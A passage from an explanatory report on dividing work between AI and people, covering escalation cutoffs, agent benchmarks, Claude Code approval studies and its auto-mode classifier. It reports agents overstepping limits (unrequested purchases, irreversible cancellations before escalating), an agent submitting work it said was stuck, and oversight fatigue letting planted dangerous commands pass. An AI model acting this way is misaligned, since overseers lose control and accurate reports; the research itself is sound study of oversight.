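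A learned router can make distinctions that a written rule can't. In medical images, for example, the reviewer's advantage may depend on a combination of faint features that nobody has named. The company should still try to describe the items the router sends to people. If a short description reproduces most of the router's choices, a written rule is the better option because it will be easier to correct when the reviewers change.

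### An agent that decides when to ask

Rules and learned routers usually assign work based on what is visible when an item arrives or when the AI has finished, but some problems appear only while the AI is working. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five essential facts removed or made unclear. A database task might ask for "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question concerned one of those facts. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the description of a database task, its questions covered 11% of the gaps. When it could also explore the database, they covered 61%. This is the best argument for letting an agent decide when to escalate, because a rule applied at the start would have missed most of those gaps.

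An agent that can stop partway also has to consider the cost of carrying on. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works this out for a small model that can hand over to a larger one, and the arithmetic is the same if the helper is a person. If finishing the job alone would cost a further K, and the only alternative is to ask now, the agent should ask when its estimated chance of success is below

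q − R/E + K/E.

At the refund desk, an agent with $2 of work still to do would have a cutoff of 0.92 instead of 0.87. The best policy waits somewhat longer than this, because a little more work may show whether the agent needs help. Shaikh also proves that the calibration error in the agent's running estimate limits the loss from escalating at the wrong moments, and concludes that better calibration matters more than a more sophisticated router.

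### The cutoffs that models already have

An agent needs a cutoff as well as an estimate, and if the prompt doesn't supply one, its behavior reflects a cutoff left over from training. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families and found that their cutoffs varied widely. The cases came from records of human decisions about hotel cancellations, loan applications, toxic comments and film preferences. The researchers analyzed a fifth set, on moral dilemmas, separately. For each case, a note gave the accuracy of a simple statistical prediction on similar cases. The model made its own prediction, then chose whether to implement it or escalate it to a person. The prompt included no information about costs.

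Every model escalated less as the accuracy given in the note rose, but their starting rates differed widely. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to find the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The table's last column uses the formula 1 − R/E to convert this cutoff into the error cost that would justify it, assuming reviewers make no mistakes.

| Model | Cutoff | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
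|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no finite cost |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no finite cost |

A cutoff over 100% means the fitted line stays above one half even at perfect accuracy. Some curves were uneven, so the exact figures are rough, but the differences between models are far too large to come from the fitting. These differences don't follow model size or family. The larger Qwen model is 25 points more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini is 38 points less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

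The researchers then recorded how often each model escalated without the note. To infer a model's estimate of its own accuracy, they used the accuracy figure that had earlier produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

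The models' estimates of their own accuracy were largely unrelated to the cutoffs below which they escalated. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, 97%, but escalated most cases because its cutoff was even higher. A manager who sees too few escalations therefore can't tell from the rate alone whether the agent is overconfident or has a low cutoff. Recalibrating its scores would help with overconfidence, and telling it how serious errors are might help with the cutoff.

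Adding the sentence about costs raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct escalation decisions from 65% to 76%, although the same sentence barely improved the small Qwen model's decisions. More reasoning without the sentence raised GPT-5-mini's share to 73%, and the two together raised it to 87%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju write in their introduction that stating costs has no effect by itself, but this holds only for the Qwen model.

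The small Qwen model learned from worked cost calculations, and what it learned carried over to the film data, which the researchers had kept out of the training. When the prompt contained no accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. On hotel bookings and loans, about 84% of its decisions were still right overall, because when the cost ratio is extreme, the right decision is the same for almost any accuracy. At a ratio of four, where the accuracy figure matters most, only 48% to 68% were right.

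### Tests of newer models

Later tests measure whether agents notice a reason to stop, a different skill from applying a cutoff to a stated probability. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task is sound and the other has a single defect, such as a conflict between two records, that should make the agent refuse or ask. An agent passed a pair only if it handled both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scored zero, and choosing between them at random could score at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 models passed fewer than half. A model's performance on the sound tasks poorly predicted how well it noticed the defects.

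Some agents also escalated too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they canceled first, then found that no suitable seat existed and reported the failure. When an agent escalates after an irreversible step, the person has to deal with the result and can no longer decide whether to take that step.

Since then, performance has improved quickly, at least for missing information. In spring 2026, Trinh and colleagues found that four leading models solved 75% to 89% of tasks when given all the facts, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask. OpenAI's models rarely asked questions. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway, and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked many poorly aimed questions about the database tasks.

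By December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page showed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%, with the older GPT-5.4 at 9.7%. The scores appear to be the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Some of the rise may come from changes in the testing, because Claude Opus 4.6 now scores 38.3%, up from 24% originally. The score doesn't penalize an agent for asking too much, though unnecessary questions take up a reviewer's time.

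Developers can train models to do this. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with 0.3 points for each question that identified a real gap and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. They also rewarded it for the share of gaps it found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so it had learned something more general than which database terms tend to be vague.

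An agent may also need to ask for permission, even when it has every fact it needs to act. Pochampally tested ten models on 156 short scenarios involving this problem. In one, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a folder, and the agent can either move a file to the trash or delete it permanently. Three computer science students labeled the scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 55% of the cases where most of them would have stopped, compared with 20% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The students agreed only moderately with each other, so these rates are more useful for comparing the models than for measuring how often each was wrong.

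The same study gives two reasons for caution when a company tests an agent before using it:

- **Wording.** Equivalent ways of asking the question changed how often GPT-OSS-20B chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.8 the largest change was 4.2 points.
- **Judging and acting.** Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of scenarios when it judged a proposed action. When it carried out the same tasks with tools, it ended only 4.2% of them with a question. All ten models asked less when acting.

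Pochampally could not isolate the cause of the drop, because in the tool tests the models also had to come up with the action themselves and the prompt never mentioned permission. Whatever the cause, a company has to test the agent while it does the work, because the agent's answers about hypothetical cases may make it look more careful than it is.

### Handing over when the person is better placed

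In most of these tests, a fixed helper holds the missing answer, so the tests don't show whether an agent can compare its own prospects with a person's, as a learned router does. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a small maze. The agent and a person each had a marker, only one marker could move per turn, and the team finished when either marker reached the target. On each turn, the agent could move its own marker or give the turn to the person, with or without recommending a direction. The researchers controlled who had the shorter route by changing the starting positions.

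| Model | Mazes solved alone | Person involved on first move, agent closer | Person involved, equal distance | Person involved, person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three models that could solve the maze alone turned to the person mostly when the person was closer. Command R, an older and weaker model, often involved the person regardless of who was closer. An overall escalation rate would hide this difference. If the three starting positions are equally common, Command R involves the person on about 43% of first moves and GPT-5.6 Sol on about 28%, so the model that divides the work worse would look more collaborative.

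This evidence about current models is encouraging, but it comes from an easy case. The agent could work out the person's advantage by counting squares on a map, whereas a refund agent can't see how well a reviewer reads courier records. Even then, the strong models kept the first move for themselves about a fifth of the time when the person was closer. Four of the study's authors played the human part, and the prompt called the person a "teammate" without saying they were human.

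No model began a game by giving the person a turn without recommending a direction. At the refund desk, the equivalent would be escalating a request with a suggested decision. The person could overrule the suggestion, as the players in the maze could, but the agent would still influence many of the decisions counted as human.

### The goal when nobody has stated one

A router always makes trade-offs, even if nobody has chosen them. In learned deferral, the loss function sets them. The basic version counts all errors equally and assigns no cost to human review, so it defers whenever the person is even slightly more accurate. At the original refund desk, where reviewers are right 97% of the time on all requests, it would send them the requests scored at 0.95 as well as the lower groups. That makes 4,000 reviews a week and a cost of $23,200, compared with $18,400 under the 0.87 rule. An engineer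 who leaves the review cost at its default of zero is also deciding how much staff time goes to reviews, probably without realizing it.

With an agent, the terms come with the model. Suppose the refund desk has no written threshold and relies on an agent with GPT-5-nano's cutoff of 91%. People review the 2,500 requests scored at 0.80 or below, and the desk spends $18,400 a week, which is as good as the calculated rule. If the company then switches to a model with the same accuracy but GPT-5-mini's cutoff of 53%, the agent decides everything itself. Reviews fall to zero and the weekly cost rises to $33,400, although nobody at the company has changed its policy. (This assumes that the cutoffs carry over from the experiment to refunds, which a company would have to test.)

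The goal may also include things other than accuracy and money. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues asked 800 people in the United States to act as managers and assign projects to a human worker or an AI. For each project, participants saw the difference in expected accuracy between the two, in percentage points, and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers gave the same choices to 21 language models.

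In the first experiment, with 200 people, about 3.5 points of enjoyment offset one point of accuracy. So when the AI would do a project 10 points better but the person would get 35 points of enjoyment from it, participants gave it to the person about half the time. They gave more weight to sparing someone an unpleasant project than to giving them a pleasant one. In the second experiment, the other 600 participants also saw whether the stakes were low, medium or high. The enjoyment needed to offset one point of accuracy rose from 3.0 points at low stakes to 4.0 at medium and 6.1 at high.

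The 21 language models also traded accuracy against enjoyment. At low stakes, 17 of them gave enjoyment more weight than people did, and at high stakes, 19 gave it less. Five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and two from DeepSeek, never chose the less accurate worker for the sake of enjoyment at high stakes. The rates also differed between models from the same company. Given a label as vague as "high stakes", one model could therefore take nearly all the enjoyable work away from people, while another could leave them some of it.

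The study shows that "assign the work sensibly" is an incomplete instruction, because people and models given the same facts assign the work differently. It doesn't establish how real managers behave, since the participants were crowd workers, the projects were imaginary, and a manager rarely has reliable figures for either accuracy or enjoyment. The models also didn't raise enjoyment themselves, because the researchers had put it in the prompt.

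A company that wants its reviewers to enjoy their work can state how much it will pay for that. At the refund desk, a request scored at 0.95 costs $3.20 more if a person decides it. If the manager wants to give reviewers 100 of these a week as a break from the hardest cases, the finance director can approve or reject the extra $320 a week.

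## Having the AI propose and a person approve

A learned router or an agent may divide the work well, but in a way that nobody at the company has agreed to. The manager can instead let the AI propose how to divide the work and require a person to approve the proposal before it takes effect. How useful that approval is depends largely on what the person has to approve.

### Items, batches, plans and rules

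At the refund desk, the AI could ask the manager to approve four different things:

| What the manager approves | Example | Decisions a week | Time for each | Hours a week | What one wrong approval affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An item | Who decides one request | 10,000 | 10 seconds | 28 | One request |
| A batch | Who takes each of ten groups of the day's requests | 50 | 5 minutes | 4 | About 200 requests |
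| A plan | Who does each step of a disputed case, such as getting courier records or phoning the customer | 50 | 3 minutes | 2.5 | One case |
| A rule change | Leave missing-parcel claims scored at 0.60 or above to the AI | 2 | 2 hours | 4 | Every such claim until someone changes the rule back |

The counts and times are invented, but ten seconds per item is realistic. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people approved or refused 18 actions by a simulated assistant one at a time, spending about eight seconds on each.

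Having a manager approve every item would take most of a full-time job and cost about $1,100 a week at $40 an hour. The desk would get little for the money, because a reviewer needs six minutes to decide a refund and a manager can't tell in ten seconds whether a request is hard. The manager can check the request's type, amount and score, but a written rule can use the same information at no cost.

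Some of the relevant facts aren't in the item itself. The manager couldn't learn from a single missing-parcel claim that reviewers get 30% of such claims wrong, because the pattern appears only when someone compares the outcomes of a hundred or so. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on approving what AI agents do, similarly notes that the information a person needs to judge one action in a sequence may lie outside that action. Five refunds of $90 to the same customer can each look reasonable to someone who doesn't see the others.

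Larger decisions also allow larger mistakes. If reviewers do get 30% of missing-parcel claims wrong, the proposed rule saves $6,000 a week. But if they are right 98% of the time, as on damage claims, the rule loses $3.20 on each of 750 claims, or $2,400 a week, until somebody notices. Wrongly approving a single item would lose only $3.20. The manager should therefore spend much longer reviewing the rule than a single item. There is time to do so because the old rule stays in force during the review.

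### What Claude Code's users approved

The best-documented case of item approval is Claude Code, which until recently asked the user's permission before most actions. With each request, it in effect proposed to carry out one action itself, and the user agreed or refused.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. Most of the commands are probably routine and safe, so the 97% alone doesn't show that users review them carelessly. If 3% of proposals are wrong, a person who checks them perfectly will approve 97%, but so will a person who rejects 3% at random and catches almost none of the errors.

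Users send back two plans in five, but some of these refusals are requests for changes, since the option for refusing a plan in Anthropic's documentation is "No, keep planning". People who ask for a plan have presumably also set aside time to read it. Even so, users are evidently finding things to disagree with.

To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic planted errors in them. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew that they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. They worked in an artificial workspace, and partway through each session the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. The automated check that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands planted early in a session,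 but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. (Each tester saw one planted command, so this compares different people.)

The testers caught very little that the check missed. They refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, when their overall catch rate would have predicted about 16. They also approved 800 commands that the check blocked. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% for the check alone to 89.6%.

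Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers probably did worse than working developers would, because the code wasn't theirs and nothing they approved could do any damage. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. The test also covers only risk screening, so it doesn't show whether the agent or the developer would do the work better, which is what the refund desk needs to know. Nor does it show how many safe commands each would have stopped. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed with Anthropic that constantly asking people to click "OK" doesn't make them safe, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

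Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though it is weaker. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

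Some developers admit that they don't check an AI's permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about these requests. Of those, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of being faster.

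Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be more careful when approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 61% of those who carefully review most of the agent's code still often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). But developers who inspect diffs, which show exactly what an edit changes, were less likely to approve without close review for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. Both surveys relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits.

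### Permissions that grew too broad

People who tire of prompts can answer them in advance by writing a rule. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands, and Anthropic says the share was rising by about a percentage point a week. It also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything. It is unclear from the wording whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

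These are human-set rules, but the people who set them probably didn't weigh the effort of a review against the harm an error could do. A developer who has approved the same test script twenty times may allow every Python command, and the rule then also covers any Python script the agent writes later. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

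Agent tools encourage users to approve actions without reviewing each one. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 commercial and open-source agent systems, 15 of which ask for approval while the agent works. The most common way to reduce the number of prompts is an "always allow" button. Each click expands what the agent may do, and the researchers found no principled mechanism for narrowing it again. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both).

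Yan's experiment suggests that people can also write rules that leave too much undecided. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved every action separately. Another first wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

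The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything separately. Their overall blocking rate for these actions was about 20 percentage points lower. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the total time, including writing the rules, did not reliably fall. The few "never" rules stopped 31 unrequested actions without a prompt. The evidence is limited because Yan recruited some of the rule writers after random assignment had ended, and the study used a simulated day with no real money at stake. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that fewer prompts will make people more careful.

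### The check that replaced the prompts

Anthropic responded by making auto mode the default, so the classifier now reviews nearly every action that isn't already decided by users' own rules or exempt as routine work. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking, then reasons through only the actions it flagged.

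On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of problems missed from about 7% to 17% among 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had labeled the action dangerous but counted a vague remark as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

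The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but the software removes the agent's explanations so they can't influence the decision. A person reading an AI's proposal doesn't have this protection, though a manager at the refund desk could get some of it by looking at the sampled claims before reading the AI's argument for the rule.

Approval in auto mode also covers less than it does under "always allow". To clear a block by message, a user has to name the action and what specifically makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers only that action. When repeated blocks pause auto mode, it resumes as soon as the user approves the blocked action, so the person may regain control for only one decision.

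An outside test of such checks had less favorable results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, whose requests were often loosely worded. One request was to delete old experiment files without saying whose, although the answer key allowed deleting only the user's own. Claude Code's check approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope and blocked 19 of the 52 permitted actions. Codex approved 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions, and Qwen Code approved 28 of 35.

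Stronger models didn't reliably help, because they lacked information that only the user had. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read stated the limit. The researchers then added one sentence to each request saying which files or services the agent could change. On the same actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its wrong blocks from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the sentence included, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action. The researchers took these sentences from the answer key, so real users would do less well. Still, the result suggests that a person's effort is most useful at the start, when stating a limit supplies information the check can't infer and saves the user from having to stay alert through fifty prompts.

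The reported gains in speed are large but hard to interpret. Anthropic says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests. These users chose auto mode, so they may have been more productive anyway, and a count of pull requests doesn't show whether the extra ones were useful. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Longer stretches are expected when most interruptions are removed, and they don't measure how much more work gets done.

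The same article, a set of interviews with satisfied customers, describes what experienced users review themselves. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, goes back to manual review before the agent's comments reach another team. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each action when the agent works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. These are category rules like the refund desk's $500 limit, and they leave people with few enough decisions that they can take each one seriously.

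### Assigning the steps of a shared plan

A coding plan mostly lists what the agent will do. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents a document editor for scientists in which plans also show who will do each step. A researcher highlights a question in their notes, the agent offers several plans for answering it, and the researcher picks one. The researcher can edit, add or delete steps, and each step has a switch for assigning it to the agent or the researcher. The agent stops when it reaches a step assigned to the researcher.

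In interviews before the tool was built, nine doctoral students said they wanted to keep higher-level reasoning and synthesis for themselves. But when 16 researchers tried the tool in a lab study, using open questions from their own projects, most gave every step to the agent, including those the plan had assigned to the researcher. Some wanted to see what the agent could do, and one said there wasn't enough time to do steps personally. Participants completed 86 steps in total. They changed who did 15 of these (17.4%), edited 28 and added 12.

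Seven of the 16 then used Cocoa for a week on their own research and kept more of the steps for themselves, including strategic decisions, developing arguments, close reading and stating what was new about an idea. One participant didn't trust the agent to state what was new because that step concerned the project's main innovation. Another said they would have given the agent more at an earlier stage of the project. The seven were volunteers who also knew the tool better by then, so the change can't be attributed to the extra time alone. Still, a single trial session may be a poor guide to how people will divide the work once they depend on the results.

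Researchers who tried Cocoa rated it easier to steer than a chat window with the same agent (a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3), but not reliably more useful. The difference may not come from the assignment switch alone, because Cocoa also lets people edit the agent's results. The lab study used GPT-4o in late 2024, and people might well give a current agent more of the steps. The study also doesn't show that participants gave the agent the right steps, since people often misjudge what to delegate.

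Cocoa's most useful feature for allocation may be that people can reassign steps partway through. A researcher who is unhappy with the agent's summary can take over the next step, so they don't have to predict the agent's ability before seeing any of its work. A refund manager could similarly approve a rule for one week's claims and check the results before extending it.

### Making approval informative

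A person's approval is informative only if they would have refused a bad proposal. Asking less often is the simplest way to make that refusal more likely. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending people more actions to review can make a system less safe, because each request uses up attention. After three hundred harmless requests, a reviewer may approve a malicious one without reading it. The company should save its requests for decisions where people want to be involved. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

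Yan's rule writers had fewer prompts and still approved more, so the content of the request matters too. Wang and colleagues found that the most informative displays, such as diffs and plans, come with the rarer kinds of approval, while the common prompt for a single command often shows only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and people who reviewed every action separately blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones. The figure in Anthropic's study was 13.6%, but unrequested actions made up more than a third of Yan's simulated day and were probably easier to watch for than a single planted command.

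The manager also needs alternatives to compare. A proposal to leave missing-parcel claims to the AI should include the expected weekly cost of doing that, of keeping the present rule, and of training reviewers to read courier records. If the AI presents only its preferred option, the manager can object but has nothing to choose instead. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing clearly whether an action can be undone, and letting people specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out the whole approach. Without that distinction, an agent may respond to a refusal by trying another route to the same result.

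To measure whether approval works, a company can plant wrong proposals, as Anthropic's vendor did, and count how many of them people reject. The software must keep planted proposals from taking effect if someone approves them. With 50 planted cases, a measured catch rate of 80% is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. The planted errors should resemble the mistakes the AI actually makes. For example, a batch that mixes missing-parcel claims with damage claims would test whether the manager notices the difference, whereas an obviously absurd allocation would test only whether they are paying attention at all.

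Testing with fake proposals works better for items and batches than for rules. A manager who considers two rule changes a week would need about a year to see 50 fake ones, even if half of all proposals were fake. Fewer, larger decisions are easier to make well but harder to test, so the company has to rely more on checking each rule's results after it takes effect.

Finally, the manager needs time to refuse. At level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer waits for approval, while at level 6 it waits only a limited time before acting. A manager with ten seconds per item and thousands waiting is formally at level 5 but has little more chance to object than at level 6. If the manager doesn't respond to a proposed rule change, the old rule should stay in place. Sending the proposal back with a question should be as easy as accepting it.

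Delay also costs money. If the missing-parcel proposal is right, the desk loses $6,000 in savings for every week of study, while adopting the proposal if it's wrong would lose $2,400 a week. On those figures, the manager shouldn't hold the proposal for a month to be certain, but taking two hours to check a sample of the claims would cost little.

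## Testing which design divides the work more accurately

A manager can check one proposed rule against a sample of past claims, but comparing whole designs takes a larger test, and a careless setup can favor one design regardless of how well it divides the work. For example, a router that sends 4,000 requests a week to reviewers will usually leave fewer errors than one that sends 2,000, even if it chooses them badly.

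### A fair test

Each design should get the same items and the same amount of human time. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), a paper on training routers, has each router rank the items and then sends the first k to the expert. It also includes a random baseline. At the refund desk, the AI alone makes 835 errors in 10,000 requests. If reviewers took 2,000 requests at random, about 728 errors would remain, a reduction of about 107. If they instead took the 2,000 with the lowest scores, 295 would remain, so selecting requests by score would remove about 433 more errors with the same number of reviews.

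The test also needs the AI alone and people alone as baselines. If reviewers handled all 10,000 requests, they would make 300 errors, about as many as the desk makes when reviewers handle only a fifth of them. Researchers should set any threshold on one batch of items and test it on another, because a threshold chosen after seeing the results will look better than it is.

It also helps to calculate a ceiling, the highest accuracy a router could reach by picking either the person's or the AI's answer for each item. To calculate it, an item counts as right if either answer is right. The ceiling is above both baselines only if people and the AI each get some items right that the other gets wrong, which researchers call *complementarity*. If reviewers also fail on the requests that the AI gets wrong, sending them those requests won't improve accuracy.

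*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 370 results and found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations where the AI was better alone, but outperformed people by 0.46 where people were better alone. The review covers several kinds of joint work, including people seeing an AI's explanations, so it is only partly about dividing items between them. Still, a company that compares its new arrangement only with its old, all-human one could miss that the AI would have done better alone.

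### An experiment with 100 images

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared people who could pass work to an AI with an AI that could pass work to people. The published article's abstract gives the direction of the results but no figures. The figures here come from the working paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, and agree with that direction.

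The task was to label 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten labels for each. The AI was an image classifier, GoogLeNet Inception v3. In August 2018, the researchers assigned 449 crowd workers to three groups. The first group labeled every image. The second could also press a button to pass an image to the AI. Its members knew how accurate the AI was and earned five cents for each right answer, whether it came from them or the AI. The third group also labeled every image, but the researchers then used the AI's answer if its score was at least 0.717 and the person's answer otherwise.

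| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People delegating to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI delegating to people | 87.0% |
| Ceiling (either one right) | 89.9% |

When the AI delegated, it gained 10.0 of the 12.9 points between its score alone and the ceiling. This didn't depend on having skilled partners, since only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone. People who could delegate did slightly better than people who couldn't, but the difference could be due to chance, and they still did worse than the AI alone.

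The phrase "AI delegating to people" overstates the AI's role, because the researchers chose the threshold and simulated the delegation after everyone had finished. They set the threshold at the average accuracy of people working alone. The refund manager would set the same threshold if reviews were free, because the formula q − R/E gives 0.717 when q = 0.717 and R = 0. The result therefore supports applying a human-set rule to an AI's scores as much as it supports giving an AI authority over the division. The experiment does show that the AI's score was a better guide to who should label an image than people's own choices were.

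The exact threshold mattered little, since accuracy stayed above 84% for thresholds between 0.65 and 0.81. The AI's scores were also unusually well calibrated, averaging 0.769 when it got 77 images right. Fügener and colleagues repeated the test in 2021 with low-resolution images to see whether the method would still work under harder conditions. The AI's accuracy fell to 54% and people's was 48%, but the combination reached about 63% with a threshold of 0.50. The researchers found that threshold on the same data, so the gain is probably slightly overstated.

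The experiment didn't hold human time equal. It also couldn't show how people behave when they receive only the items an AI passes on, because everyone in the third group had labeled all 100 images. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, studied that situation with 196 participants and found that AI delegation improved both performance and satisfaction, whether or not people knew that an AI had chosen their items. They attribute this to people's greater confidence in their ability to do the task. This is some evidence that people don't work worse on items an AI has picked for them. But it doesn't show that an AI router divides work better than a written threshold, and people will tend to score higher under any router that sends them items they are good at.

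### Why people delegated badly

Fügener and colleagues blame poor *metaknowledge*, the knowledge of which items one can and cannot handle correctly. In a second study, 453 workers rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group chose freely which images to delegate. The researchers advised another group to delegate every image rated below 4, and software delegated those images automatically for the last group.

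| Group | Images delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Strategy explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Strategy enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People delegated more than twice as much once they had a strategy, so they weren't reluctant to use the AI. But neither version of the strategy did reliably better than the AI alone, which scored 77.0%. People felt less certain and delegated more as the 59 easier images got harder, but neither certainty nor delegation was clearly related to difficulty on the 41 images that fewer than 70% of people could label.

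People did have some metaknowledge, however. In the free-choice group, they were right on 87% of the images they kept and rated 4, compared with 68% of those rated 3 and 43% of those rated 1. If the enforced group had also been right on 87% of the images it kept, and the AI had been right on its usual 77% of the rest, the total would have been about 84%. It was only 77.5%, for two likely reasons. People may have overstated their certainty to keep images from the AI, as the researchers suspect. The AI may also have done worse than usual on the images people found hard. If so, better self-knowledge would have helped less than it seems, because the AI would not have been much better than people at the images they wanted to give away.

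Feedback didn't help either in a 2021 experiment with 289 people. Those who saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after every image delegated 12.4% of images, compared with 12.0% for those who didn't, and the two groups were about equally accurate. This is weak evidence about training, because both groups were less than 55% accurate, which the researchers link to careless work by online participants during the pandemic. Refund reviewers who see the same kinds of claims for years may also judge their own ability better than crowd workers do.

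None of these groups tested an AI proposal that a person approves. A manager who approves allocations one at a time has to judge whether a reviewer would do better than the AI on each item, and Fügener's participants struggled to judge even whether they themselves would do better. Testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the planted dangerous commands, which gives no reason to expect better results from item-by-item approval.

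### Measuring where the AI should act alone

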